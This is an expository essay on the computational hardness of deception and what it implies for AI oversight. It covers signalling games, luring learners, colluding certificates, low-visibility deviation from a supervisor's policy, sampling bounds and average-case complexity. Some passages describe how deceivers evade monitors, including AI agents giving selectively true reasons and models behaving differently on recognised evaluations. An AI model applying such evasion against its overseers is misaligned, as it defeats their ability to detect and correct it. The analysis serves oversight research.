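*Honest signaling in zero-sum games is hard; and lying is even harder!* (Rubinstein, 2019) models two players, Alice and Bob, who are about to play a zero-sum game but don't know exactly which one. Sam knows which game it is, wants Alice to win, and sends both players a public signal. Sam first announces a rule for choosing the signal based on the game. An honest Sam follows that rule, while a dishonest Sam follows a different one and both players still believe the announcement.

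Rubinstein's motivating example is a mechanic who inspects a used car. The mechanic promises to report any problem found in an hour, but secretly favours the seller and always reports that the car is in excellent condition. The best lie is easy to find here, but in general it is NP-hard even to approximate the best pair of rules, one to announce and one to follow. When Alice's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to get within 1 − 2^(−n) of the best expected payoff. Any pair of rules is within 1 of the best, so an efficient liar can guarantee almost nothing better than that.

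The proof combines a common game with a rare one that occurs with probability 2^(−n). In the common game, Alice wins 1 if Bob picks any of the first n actions and nothing if Bob picks the last. In the rare game, Bob does better with the first n actions only if an honest signal carries enough useful information, and deciding whether any rule can supply such signals is NP-hard. If Sam finds such a rule, Sam announces it and then sends its signals in the common game too, so Bob picks one of the first n actions nearly every time. If no such rule exists, Bob always picks the last action. The deception is therefore hard because Sam must find an announcement that would be worth acting on if it were true.

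Honest signalling is easier, at least when the error is measured in points. Rubinstein cites an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues that gets within any fixed error in quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n), which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. Rubinstein also proved that honest signallers could not do much better, but that proof assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since been refuted. A similar bound by Bhaskar and colleagues assumes instead that it is hard to find a large clique planted in a random graph. The theorem about lying assumes only P ≠ NP, so the refutation does not affect it.

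Like the half-truth model, this one requires a trusting audience. Rubinstein expects that if the game were repeated indefinitely, Alice and Bob would eventually stop believing the signals.

### Luring a learner

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study deception over many rounds. The deceiver plays against a learner that always picks the action that would have done best against the deceiver's past moves. They compare the deceiver to a pool shark, who plays badly until someone agrees to play for money.

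In one game from Ahmadi and colleagues, the learner gains a point for matching the deceiver's choice of a or b and loses one for failing. The learner can also choose c, which earns it a tiny sum unless the deceiver plays c too and takes a large prize from it, say 100 points. The deceiver plays b, then a, then c, winning a point in each of the first two rounds. By the third round it has played a and b once each, so c looks best to the learner, and the deceiver collects the prize. Announcing a fixed strategy in advance would earn the deceiver almost nothing, because the learner would avoid c if the deceiver had any real chance of playing it. Ahmadi and colleagues call the difference between the deceiver's best possible total and its total from the best announced strategy the deception bonus.

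Finding the best sequence is hard in general, and their reduction from 3-SAT turns the lure into a combination lock. The deceiver has two moves for each variable, one to set it true and one to set it false, and a final move called Done. The learner has an action for each variable, an action for each clause, and its own Done. With three variables, the learner's scores after three rounds are as follows:

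- Done has a score of −3.
- A variable's action has −4 if the deceiver set that variable exactly once, but −2 or 0 if the deceiver set it more often.
- A clause's action has −4 or less if some move made the clause true, and 0 otherwise.

The learner therefore picks Done only if the deceiver has set every variable once and satisfied every clause. If the deceiver plays Done in the same round, it wins a prize far larger than everything else in the game. Any method that guarantees a constant fraction of the best total must find a satisfying assignment whenever one exists. Ahmadi and colleagues also rule out getting within T^α points of the best total over T rounds, for any constant α between 0 and 1, unless P = NP. Both results hold even in zero-sum games. No one yet knows whether the problem stays hard in zero-sum games with whole-number payoffs that are small compared with the number of rounds.

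A learner that changes its behaviour slowly can be just as hard to exploit optimally. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can play near-optimally against multiplicative weights, a standard rule that gradually shifts probability towards actions that have done well. A polynomial-time method's shortfall from the optimal payoff can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

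When there are few possible moves, the deceiver can find the best sequence exactly. The learner only looks at how often each move has occurred, so an algorithm can track these counts and ignore the order of the moves. With three moves and 25 rounds, it has to consider about 3,300 combinations of counts instead of 847 billion possible sequences. Even a small game can require many rounds, though. In one where the deceiver has five moves, the first chance at the prize comes in round 12,901.

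Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the deception bonus in small random games, with payoffs drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They varied the number of actions with the rounds fixed at 25, and the number of rounds with the actions fixed at three, running 500 trials for each setting. In zero-sum games, the average bonus was substantial and grew with the number of actions. In games where the players' interests could partly coincide, it was consistently low and roughly flat as actions were added. In both kinds of game, it grew about in proportion to the number of rounds, so the learner kept losing at a steady rate.

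The deceiver can earn some of that bonus without deceiving the learner in the ordinary sense. Because the learner is deterministic, the deceiver can predict its next action and play the best reply, as it does in the first two rounds of the game with the prize. The bonus also depends on the learning rule. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Mansour and colleagues that characterises the rules that allow no deception bonus.

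### Certificates that mislead an auditor

*Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) considers a classifier made of two parts. A prover picks out a feature of an input, called a certificate, and a verifier decides whether to accept it as evidence that the input belongs to a class. An auditor can measure how often the verifier accepts inputs from the class and how often an adversary can fool it with inputs from outside the class. If both results are good, the auditor would like to conclude that the certificates are informative, for example to check whether a hiring system relies on applicants' race or sex.

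The two parts can collude to defeat this. Suppose the class consists of four images with a different letter each, and a fifth image with four digits. Outside the class are one image with all four letters and four images with one of the digits each. A verifier that accepts any letter as proof of membership is right about four of the five images on each side. Yet each letter appears once inside the class and once outside, so an "A" is no evidence of whether an image belongs to the class. With 99 letters and 99 digits, the verifier would be right 99% of the time, and the certificates would still be uninformative. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) named this pattern asymmetric feature correlation.

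Wäldchen proves that it is NP-hard to find the least informative certificates that still pass the auditor's tests. The reduction starts from the problem of choosing k points in a graph with as many connections among them as possible. Each connection becomes a pair of inputs from the class, with two possible certificates, one honest and one misleading. If the colluders use the misleading one, an adversary can fool the verifier on two inputs outside the class, which stand for the ends of the connection. The colluders can have at most k such failures and still pass, so they need to find the k points with the most connections among them.

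If a further conjecture about dense subgraphs holds, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an approximation factor better than about m^(1/8), where m is the number of certificates. This is a weak barrier, since the factor is only about 5.6 for a million certificates. Ignoring constants, the theorem does not rule out an efficient method that always achieves a sixth of the maximum.

Wäldchen sees the result as some evidence that colluders will find this trick hard to use, but warns that it is a worst-case result. Classification is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet machine learning handles real examples well.

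### The best deception and a good enough one

In some models the deceiver has the easy problem. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) shows how a follower that can fake any payoffs can find the best fake in polynomial time. The method solves one optimisation problem for each reply the follower could end up making and keeps the best result. In one example, a follower that would earn 0.1 honestly can earn 1 by faking its payoffs. The leader has the harder problem, since Gan and colleagues proved that planning for deceptive followers is hard even to approximate.

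*Optimal Deceptive and Reference Policies for Supervisory Control* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2019) finds a similar imbalance. The supervisor prescribes a policy and observes where the agent goes, but not which actions it takes. In the paper's example, the prescribed policy leads to a certain state in one run out of ten, and the agent wants to reach it in one run out of five. It can do this by taking a direct route 11% of the time. The resulting Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is only 0.04, compared with 2.30 if the agent always took the direct route. A supervisor would need dozens of runs to notice. Finding the least conspicuous policy is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods solve efficiently. The supervisor's problem, choosing a policy that makes such deviations stand out, is nonconvex, which rules out those methods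 but does not prove that the problem is NP-hard.

The agent in this example can use any policy that meets its target without attracting attention. Most deceivers are in this position. An agent that wants to get one harmful change past a reviewer needs only a deception that works on that reviewer, while the hardness theorems are about finding the optimal deception or one guaranteed to achieve a given fraction of the optimal value.

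The theorems are still relevant despite this distinction. In the half-truth construction, the adversary can either make the observer almost certain or achieve almost nothing, so on those instances a sufficient deception is as hard to find as the best one. But a deceiver that can't find a suitable half-truth can behave honestly and wait for an easier opportunity, such as the machine whose seller only has to withhold seven reports.

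These theorems therefore give an overseer no more reason for comfort than the theorems about detection give for alarm. Both kinds concern the worst case and leave open how often hard instances occur. Researchers have studied that question most closely in elections, where they once hoped that NP-hardness would protect against manipulation.

Recorded half-truths by AI agents look more like the easy cases. In examples from *Trilemma* (2026), language-model agents keep one reason for a choice private and give their colleagues other reasons that are true. One agent's reasoning before such a message includes the line "I'm not fabricating facts; I'm selecting true facts." The agent needed only one plausible, true reason and did not have to search through all the possible combinations of facts. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) found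 that the audience can also be an AI agent.

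## The argument from NP-hardness to failed oversight, premise by premise

The theorems are sometimes taken to show that AI oversight cannot work. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Detecting deception is NP-hard.
2. P differs from NP.
3. Overseers need a detector that is fast and right on every instance.
4. Real instances are large.
5. Therefore oversight fails.

The essayist Gwern criticises a similar argument about AI capability in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The argument is that most tasks worth doing are NP-hard and therefore feasible only at small sizes, so even the best AI will solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals and gain little. Gwern replies that the hardness proofs generally concern exact, deterministic methods that work on every input, and that a real agent doesn't need any of these properties. An overseer is also an agent with a hard task, so many of Gwern's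 replies apply to oversight.

### Hardness and the P versus NP assumption

The formula-guarded agent shows that the first premise, that detecting deception is NP-hard, is true when detection means deciding from an agent's full description whether there is any input on which it deceives. The proof does not apply to judging a single run, where the usual obstacle is missing information.

Nobody has proved that P differs from NP. Part of the evidence that it does is that decades of attempts to find fast algorithms have failed. In October 2026, this kind of evidence turned out to be unreliable for several other hardness hypotheses. But each of those held that a particular running time was essentially the best possible, so a tiny improvement could refute it. Proving P = NP would require a far larger improvement.

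P ≠ NP rules out only polynomial running times. A method that takes n^(log2 log2 n) steps is not polynomial, yet it needs at most n^4 steps for any input up to length 65,536. Concluding that detection takes roughly exponential time requires a stronger assumption. The Exponential Time Hypothesis used to be that assumption, but Brunner and colleagues propose replacing it with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any constant ε above zero.

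The bound this gives for another problem depends on how much the reduction lengthens the formula. For an instance of length 10,000, ignoring constants and ε, the bound is around 2^10,000 steps if the reduction keeps the length about the same. If the reduction squares the length, the bound falls to 2^100 steps, and if it cubes the length, to about 3 million, which a laptop can run in well under a second. The problem is NP-hard in all three cases. The formula-guarded agent is an example of the first because its description simply contains the formula.

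### Being right on every instance

If the first two premises are true and P ≠ NP, no efficient detector can correctly decide for every agent whether it can ever deceive. An overseer therefore has to give up some speed, generality or accuracy, and whether oversight fails depends on how much it gives up.

One option is to accept approximate answers. By June 2003, eleven months before Helsgaun's tour of Sweden was proved optimal, researchers had shown that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units. According to Eurasia Review, this meant Helsgaun's tour was at most 69 units too long, or about 0.008%. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that was within 0.0474% of the optimum.

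An overseer can approximate the question of whether an agent ever deceives by estimating how often it deceives. If the overseer tries 10,000 random settings of a formula-guarded agent, the measured share of deceptive settings will be within about one percentage point of the true share 95% of the time, however many settings there are. But the overseer cannot use this sample to distinguish an agent that never deceives from one that deceives in a single setting, and that distinction is what makes the exact problem hard. For several of the Stackelberg and signalling problems above, even approximation is NP-hard.

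A detector may also answer "don't know". *An Atypical Survey of Typical-Case Heuristic Algorithms* (Hemaspaandra and Williams, 2012) discusses "errorless" heuristics, which sometimes decline to answer but are always right when they say yes or no. Suppose an overseer has to approve 10,000 agent configurations a month, and an errorless tool settles 98% of them within its time limit. People could review the remaining 200 in 100 hours at half an hour each, which is less than one full-time job, or the overseer could refuse all 200. A fast, errorless tool like this would not contradict any theorem. But it would be of little use if nearly all the deceptive agents were among the 200 and the reviewers could not settle those cases either.

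Another option is to allow errors in only one direction. For example, the rule of rejecting every agent that has a branch for defending when weak errs only by rejecting honest agents. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are deceptive, and the rule rejects all 10 along with 50 honest ones. All 940 approved agents are honest, but about 5% of the honest agents have been rejected. Only one in six rejected agents is deceptive, which is acceptable if rejected agents are easy to replace.

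A tester who reports only deception that actually occurred can still make the opposite kind of error by missing a deceiver. Repeating the test can make this less likely. If each random test has a 10% chance of exposing a deceptive agent, 44 independent tests will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if the chance is 2^(−100), no feasible number of tests is enough.

### How rare a heuristic's errors can be

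The overseer might instead use a detector that is occasionally wrong in either direction, without warning. Hemaspaandra and Williams survey results that limit how rare such errors can be. The results apply to deterministic polynomial-time heuristics for NP-hard problems, and the error count is the number of the 2^n strings of n bits that a heuristic gets wrong.

| Errors among inputs of length n | What would follow |
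|---|---|
| At most polynomially many, such as n^3 | P = NP |
| At most quasi-polynomially many, such as n^(log n) | Every problem in NP has a quasi-polynomial algorithm, and EXP = NEXP |
| Subexponentially many, meaning at most 2^(n^ε) for every ε above zero once n is large enough | The polynomial hierarchy collapses |

EXP and NEXP are the exponential-time counterparts of P and NP. The polynomial hierarchy starts with the classes P, NP and coNP and continues to higher levels with classes such as Σ2P. If it collapsed, all the classes above some level would be the same. Most complexity theorists expect none of these things to be true.

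The first row holds because a heuristic with few errors could solve every instance exactly if combined with a short list of those errors. One would run the heuristic and then check once whether the instance is on the list. Ogiwara and Watanabe proved in 1991 that a list this sparse cannot be enough to solve an NP-hard problem in this way unless P = NP. The same limits apply to errorless heuristics if one counts "don't know" answers instead of errors.

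Under these bounds, a heuristic that made at most n^3 errors at every length n would prove P = NP, even though n^3 is 10^18 at a length of one million bits. But there are 2^1,000,000 strings of that length, and for some NP-hard problems the theorems do not rule out a heuristic that gets only 2^1000 of them wrong. Its error rate would be 2^(−999,000), a decimal point followed by about 300,000 zeros.

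An NP-complete problem with such a heuristic is easy to build. One way is to start with any NP-complete problem and add to each instance a string of ones as long as the square of the instance's length, so that an instance of 1,000 bits grows to about a million. The padded problem is still NP-complete, because adding the ones is quick. Almost no string of a million bits has the right form, so a heuristic that always answers "no" is wrong on at most about 2^1000 of them. But it is useless to anyone who asks only about properly padded instances, because it is wrong whenever the answer is yes.

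An algorithm can also fail on many inputs and still work well on those that arise in practice. Hemaspaandra and Williams note that modern SAT solvers need exponential time on random formulas, so with a polynomial time limit they would fail on a great many. They nevertheless solve a huge variety of formulas from industry. Similarly, nearly all strings of a given length describe no agent, and most of the rest describe agents that nobody would build. An overseer's error rate on the agents that developers submit depends on the probability distribution those agents come from, so an error count over all strings gives almost no information about it.

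Cryptographers need problems that are almost always hard, and *NP-hard problems aren't always hard* explains that NP-hardness does not guarantee this. Widely used cryptographic systems rely on problems such as factoring large numbers, which nobody has shown to be NP-hard. For the same reason, the NP-hardness of detecting deception is not enough to show that an agent's deception will stay hidden.

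### Growth rates and actual sizes

Language models can have billions of weights, which supports the premise that real instances are large, but whether an instance is too large to solve depends on the method. At n = 1,000, a polynomial method that takes n^10 steps needs 10^30 steps, while an exponential method that takes 1.01^n steps needs about 21,000. The polynomial method only becomes faster at around n = 9,200.

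Two results from October 2026 show how loosely growth rates can relate to practical running times. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem asks for the distance between every two points in a network of n points, and the classical methods take about n^3 steps. Nobody had lowered either exponent for decades. Researchers hypothesized that nobody could, and used those hypotheses to argue that many other problems were hard. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both hypotheses with an algorithm that Anthropic's Claude discovered, which lowered the exponents from 2 to 1.9992 and from 3 to 2.9995.

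If we ignore constant factors, the new exponent for 3SUM saves about 1.6% of the work on a list of a billion numbers. Halving the work would require a list of 2^1250 numbers, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For shortest paths, the saving on a network of a million points is about 0.7%. People could already compute shortest paths before the hypotheses were refuted, and the refutation does not make route planning noticeably faster.

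The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is similar. Majdoddin also studied a more favourable case than general 3-SAT, counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables. Even there, and with Majdoddin's improvements, the bound for Anthropic's algorithm beats the best older methods only from about 2^420 clauses. Russell Impagliazzo, who proposed the hypothesis with Ramamohan Paturi, expects almost nobody to see immediate consequences, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). Ryan Williams, who had long doubted the hypothesis, also calls the result theoretical but thinks it opens the way to much more efficient computing. A hardness theorem about detection may likewise shape what is possible in the long run, but it does not make any existing check slower.

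The length of an instance may also be the wrong thing to measure. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it can be solved efficiently as long as one stated feature of the instance stays small, even when the instance is long. One example is Cluster Editing, the problem of deciding whether adding or removing at most k links can split a network into separate groups in which every member is linked to every other. An overseer might use it to find teams among agents that exchange messages.

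The problem is NP-hard, but *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) describes an older algorithm that takes about 1.62^k steps plus a polynomial in the size of the network, where k is the number of links that must change to divide the network cleanly into groups. With 1,000 agents and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10^95 ways to choose which links to change, but the exponential part of the algorithm takes only about 15,000 steps. At k = 100 it would take about 10^21, so the algorithm helps only if the network is already close to a clean division.

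Something similar applies to the formula-guarded agent. If it observes 1,000 bits but its formula mentions only 15 of them, an overseer who can read the formula needs to check at most 2^16 settings, or 65,536. It is hard to find a feature that is small in real agents and also makes them easier to check. Limiting the width of a neural network is not enough, because verification is NP-complete even for networks at most four units wide.

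### What sampling can establish

An overseer who only wants to know that failures are rare can run random trials. Suppose an agent fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. For p equal to one in a million and n equal to 3 million, this is about e^(−3), or just under 5%. If 3 million trials produce no failures, the overseer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million. In general, showing that the rate is below p with this confidence takes about 3/p trials without a failure, which gives the earlier figure of 3 billion for one in a billion. If exactly one trial fails, establishing the one-in-a-million bound takes about 4.7 million trials.

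If each trial takes ten minutes, 1,000 copies of the agent running in parallel need about three weeks to complete 3 million trials and about 57 years to complete 3 billion. That is a lot of computation, but this has nothing to do with P versus NP.

Yao's conclusion is much bleaker. Yao describes a "death valley" between the failure rates that overseers can verify, such as 1%, and those that high-stakes uses require, which are below one in a million. Yao places a tolerance of one in a billion well inside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system.

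The accompanying proof does not support this. An agent with m input bits that fails on exactly one input has a failure rate of 2^(−m). The proof works only if the tolerance is too strict for that agent to pass, so it covers only tolerances below 2^(−m). With 30 input bits, 2^(−30) is about 0.93 in a billion, so a tolerance of one in a billion is too loose for the proof to apply. With 29 bits the proof does apply, but an overseer can try all of the roughly 537 million inputs. As the number of input bits grows, the fixed tolerance moves further outside the range the theorem covers, which is the reverse of what Yao claims. It can still be hard to decide whether a failure rate is slightly above or slightly below the tolerance, but an overseer rarely needs to know that.

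Yao also calculates that a system making 1,000 decisions a second with a failure rate of one in a billion would fail about every 11.6 days, or 31 times a year. This is a good reason to worry about small failure rates, and Großmann makes the same point about systems that people use millions of times. At that speed, however, the system would complete 3 billion trials in about 35 days. In general, to be 95% confident that a system will fail less than once on average in a given period, testers have to run it without failure for about three times that period, or divide the time among many copies. If the period is 100 years, the test would take 300 years with one copy, or about four months with 1,000.

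All of these figures depend on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent and come from the same mix of situations as deployment.** Three million variations on 100 scenarios may reveal nothing about a scenario that the testers left out.
- **Someone can see the failures.** If the check notices only one deception in ten, then 3 million clean results bound the true rate at one in 100,000. In the signalling game, if the log omits S's strength, the results give no bound at all.
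- **The agent behaves the same way under test.** Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. An agent that could recognise every test might pass all 3 billion.

These weaknesses are serious for deception, especially the last. If capable systems seek out the rare inputs on which oversight fails, as Yao expects, random sampling can fail even when every computation involved is easy.

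### From hard detection to failed oversight

Großmann reads the theorems as ruling out only a general procedure for certifying alignment across open-ended deployment. Großmann still considers worst-case analysis appropriate for general guarantees, because they have to hold in rare and difficult cases too. On this reading, the theorems bear directly on a standard procedure for certifying that any agent a developer submits will never deceive anyone, but much less on an overseer who approves one agent for a limited set of tasks and keeps checking on it. Großmann's conclusion that alignment is not solvable in general also relies on evidence about evasion of monitoring, imperfect training objectives and the accumulation of rare failures.

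An overseer can also change the problem, one of the strategies Gwern describes. Warehouse owners put lines and barcodes on the floor so that their robots don't need to see as well as people do. Similarly, an overseer can refuse agents that are hard to check or restrict what they receive as input. An agent that accepts only 20 yes-or-no settings and has no memory or other inputs has about a million possible inputs, so a tester can try them all. The hardness proofs use agents constructed to be hard to check, but in practice the overseer often has some say in which agent is used. However, a heavily restricted agent may not be useful enough for anyone to want it.

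Gwern also draws a comparison with computer security. The documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US National Security Agency intercepted computers in the mail, tapped cables and stole keys. It could read much encrypted traffic without a breakthrough in factoring, so the exact difficulty of factoring was among the least important influences on a system's security. The same may well be true of oversight. An agent that can act where nobody keeps a log does not need a deception that is computationally hard to find, and even a perfect algorithm for analysing logs would not catch it.

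The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, quoted by Gwern, observes that P ≠ NP would limit all classical digital computation and plausibly human brains as well. In his example, robots would not have to solve NP-hard problems efficiently to defeat humanity; they would only need better imperfect heuristics than people have. The same applies to an overseer and a deceptive agent. Neither can solve every hard instance, so the outcome depends on whose heuristics work better on the instances that arise, and NP-hardness does not determine whose will.

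## Hard in the worst case and hard on average

How well a heuristic works in practice depends on how the instances it is given are generated. Average-case complexity theory, which Leonid Levin founded in the 1980s, makes this precise. Bogdanov and Trevisan (2008), in *Average-Case Complexity*, define its basic object, a distributional problem, as a decision problem together with a probability distribution over the instances of each size. For example, the decision problem of satisfiability becomes a distributional problem when the formulas' clauses are drawn at random. The theory mostly deals with samplable distributions, meaning those from which a fast randomised program can draw instances.

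### What "easy on average" means

A polynomial mean running time is a poor definition of "easy on average" because the mean is too sensitive to rare inputs. Suppose a method takes n^2 steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2^n. If all 2^n inputs are equally likely, the slow one adds only one step to the mean. But if a different type of computer squares every running time, the mean for 100-bit inputs jumps from about 10,000 steps to more than 10^30, although the method is still fast on all but one input. The median is not sensitive enough to slow inputs, since a method can have a good median and still take exponential time on 30% of them.

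Levin's solution was to let an algorithm be slow as long as slow inputs are rare, and rarer the slower they are. In one version of the definition, an algorithm is efficient on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant ε above zero such that, for inputs of size n and every T,

probability(running time ≥ T) ≤ p(n) / T^ε

If p(n) = n, ε = 1/2 and n = 100, the algorithm may need a million steps on at most 10% of inputs, 100 million on at most 1%, and 10 billion on at most 0.1%. *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (Impagliazzo, 1995) explains this as a limit on anyone who wants to pose hard problems. Someone drawing instances at random would need about 1,000 draws or more to find one that takes 10 billion steps, so harder instances also take more work to find.

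An equivalent definition uses errorless heuristics, which may answer "don't know" but never answer wrongly. The user picks a failure rate δ, and the algorithm must run in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and answer "don't know" with probability at most δ. A looser standard also allows wrong answers at that rate. A problem is hard on average if no algorithm meets the chosen standard, which can happen even if 99% of its instances are easy.

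### Why one does not follow from the other

There is a distribution under which every problem that is hard in the worst case is also hard on average. It gives each string x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)), where K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. If an algorithm fails on some input of length n, then "the first input of length n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of one such input. That input therefore has a fairly high probability, so the algorithm fails noticeably often. But no program can compute K, and this distribution does not describe any practical source of instances.

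Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP makes any NP problem hard on average over a samplable distribution. The most direct proof would be a reduction that decides whether an arbitrary formula is satisfiable by putting random-looking questions to a solver that is right on most instances. Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow, and later Bogdanov and Trevisan, found strong evidence that no such reduction exists if all the questions must be fixed before any are answered.

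In the simplest case, each question looks like a draw from the same distribution, whatever the original formula was. Suppose the answer is yes for 30% of such draws, and the reduction, repeated many times, generates 10,000 questions. Someone who wants to convince a sceptic that a formula is unsatisfiable could answer them all and give a certificate for every yes. They couldn't fake a certificate, and if they answered no to many questions whose true answer is yes, they would give well under 3,000 certificates. The sceptic could therefore trust most of the answers and use the reduction to decide whether the formula is satisfiable. Unsatisfiable formulas would then have short, checkable proofs of a kind that would make the polynomial hierarchy collapse. A reduction that chooses later questions based on earlier answers could still exist.

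*The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes two partial results. The first is that if NP problems have no fast randomised algorithm, then for every fixed algorithm there is a samplable distribution on which it often errs. The distribution may differ for each algorithm, so the result does not provide one that is hard for all of them. The second is Shuichi Hirahara's 2021 proof that if every problem in the polynomial hierarchy were easy on average, all of them would have worst-case algorithms that take 2^(O(n/log n)) steps. For n = 1,000 and ignoring constants, that is about 2^100 steps, far fewer than 2^1,000 but still not feasible.

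Lattice problems come closest to linking NP-hardness to average-case hardness. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, and the task is to estimate the distance from one point to its nearest neighbour. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that a method for solving certain random problems would yield approximate answers for every lattice. Later versions of the proof assume that estimating the distance to within a factor of about n is hard in the worst case. But even the more precise task of estimating it to within a factor of about √n is in both NP and coNP, which suggests that it is not NP-hard. The average-case hardness therefore depends on the worst-case hardness of a problem that is probably easier than the NP-hard ones.

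### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo sorts the possibilities into five worlds and illustrates them with a story about Professor Grouse and the young Gauss. Grouse wants to humiliate Gauss by giving him problems he cannot solve, but Grouse must later show the class an answer that is easy to check.

| World | What is true there | What Grouse can do |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | Nothing, because Gauss can solve any problem whose answer is easy to check |
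| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average under every samplable distribution | Find a hard problem, but only with an effort comparable to solving it |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Easily set problems that neither of them can solve |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption is impossible | Set hard problems and know the answers |
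| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption is possible | Agree with another pupil, in front of Gauss, on a problem that only those two can answer |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Proving P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica but leave the other four worlds possible. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) confirms that nobody yet knows which world we live in.

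Deciding whether a formula-guarded agent ever deceives is NP-complete in all five worlds, but the consequences for an overseer differ. In Heuristica, a fast method could settle the question for all but a small share of agents, whatever fast process produced them. In Pessiland, someone could mass-produce agents whose honesty nobody, including their maker, could determine. In Minicrypt and Cryptomania, the maker could know an input on which the agent deceives while the overseer has no feasible way to find one.

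Heuristica is slightly less convenient than it sounds, because the time needed to solve a problem can grow with the time someone spent producing it. Suppose solving a problem always takes twice as long as producing it, and producing each new problem requires solving the previous one. The total time then triples with every problem, and after ten problems it is 59,049 times the time spent producing the first.

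### Random 3-SAT

The best-studied natural example is random 3-SAT. A generator takes n variables and draws m clauses independently, choosing three different variables for each clause and negating each variable with probability one half. How hard the formulas are to solve depends mainly on the ratio of clauses to variables.

Any given assignment makes a random clause true with probability 7/8, so the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2^n × (7/8)^m. This falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.19 clauses per variable, and nearly all large formulas above that ratio are unsatisfiable. The change from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable comes at a lower ratio. *The Satisfiability Threshold for Non-Uniform Random 2-SAT* (Friedrich and Rothenberger, 2019) gives a numerical estimate of 4.26 for 3-SAT and proved bounds of 3.52 and 4.4898. At a ratio of 4.26, many formulas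 with 500 variables have no satisfying assignments, but the mean is about 10^27 because a minority have enormous numbers of them.

Solvers have the most trouble near this threshold. With few clauses, most formulas have many solutions and a solver soon finds one. With many clauses, a solver that tries values soon runs into contradictions. Near the threshold, solutions are scarce and a wrong choice may not lead to a contradiction until much later.

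In a high-school research project, *Phase Transition and Network Structure in Realistic SAT Problems*, Kambhampati and Liu (2013) measured the effort needed to solve SAT formulas. They wrote a solver that backtracks whenever it reaches a contradiction, and ran it on 100 formulas at each ratio of clauses to variables from 0 to 10, in steps of 0.1. They recorded the median processor time and number of backtracks. Formulas from the standard generator followed the known pattern, in which those within a narrow band of ratios are hard and those on either side are easy.

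They then changed the generator. In one version, each time a variable appeared, it became more likely to appear again. In another, clauses tended to combine variables from the same neighbourhood. In both cases, the transition from easy to hard came at a lower ratio than with the standard generator.

Friedrich and Rothenberger's theorem shows how such a shift can happen in 2-SAT, where each clause has two parts and problems can be solved in polynomial time. If the generator picks variable i with probability p_i and no single variable dominates, the threshold is at 1/(p_1² + ... + p_n²) clauses. For 1,000 equally likely variables, the threshold is 1,000 clauses. If 100 of the variables split half the picks evenly and the other 900 split the rest evenly, it drops to 360.

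Above the 3-SAT threshold, correctly calling a random formula unsatisfiable is very different from proving it. At ten clauses per variable, a program that calls every large random formula unsatisfiable is almost never wrong. An errorless program has to refute each formula by proving that no assignment works. For a formula with m clauses and n variables, one simple method sets a variable to true, which leaves about 3m/(2n) clauses with two parts, and checks whether those clauses contradict each other. It then does the same with the variable set to false. Since random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, this method needs roughly 2n²/3 clauses, or about 667,000 for 1,000 variables.

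The best efficient refutation method in Bogdanov and Trevisan's survey needs somewhat more than n^1.5 clauses, or about 32 per variable at this size, ignoring constants. Above about n^1.4 clauses, or 16 per variable, most formulas have a short certificate of unsatisfiability, but the survey gives no fast way to find it. With a fixed number of clauses per variable, most unsatisfiable formulas have no short proof by resolution, a method that repeatedly combines two clauses into a new one that follows from them. Standard SAT solvers in effect build resolution proofs, so their running time on these formulas grows exponentially with n, though more slowly with more clauses per variable. The algorithms that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis solve every 3-SAT formula in subexponential time, so they must work in some other way.

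If someone builds formula-guarded agents from random formulas with three clauses per variable, nearly all the agents deceive on some input, and known algorithms can find such an input. With ten clauses per variable, nearly all the agents are honest, so an overseer who approves them all is almost never wrong, even if the overseer can't prove that any particular agent is honest. But if the builder first picks an assignment and then keeps only clauses that the assignment satisfies, every agent deceives on some input and the same overseer is always wrong. The problem and the numbers of variables and clauses are the same in these last two cases, and only the distribution of formulas differs. A claim that a "typical" instance is easy or hard is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the distribution.

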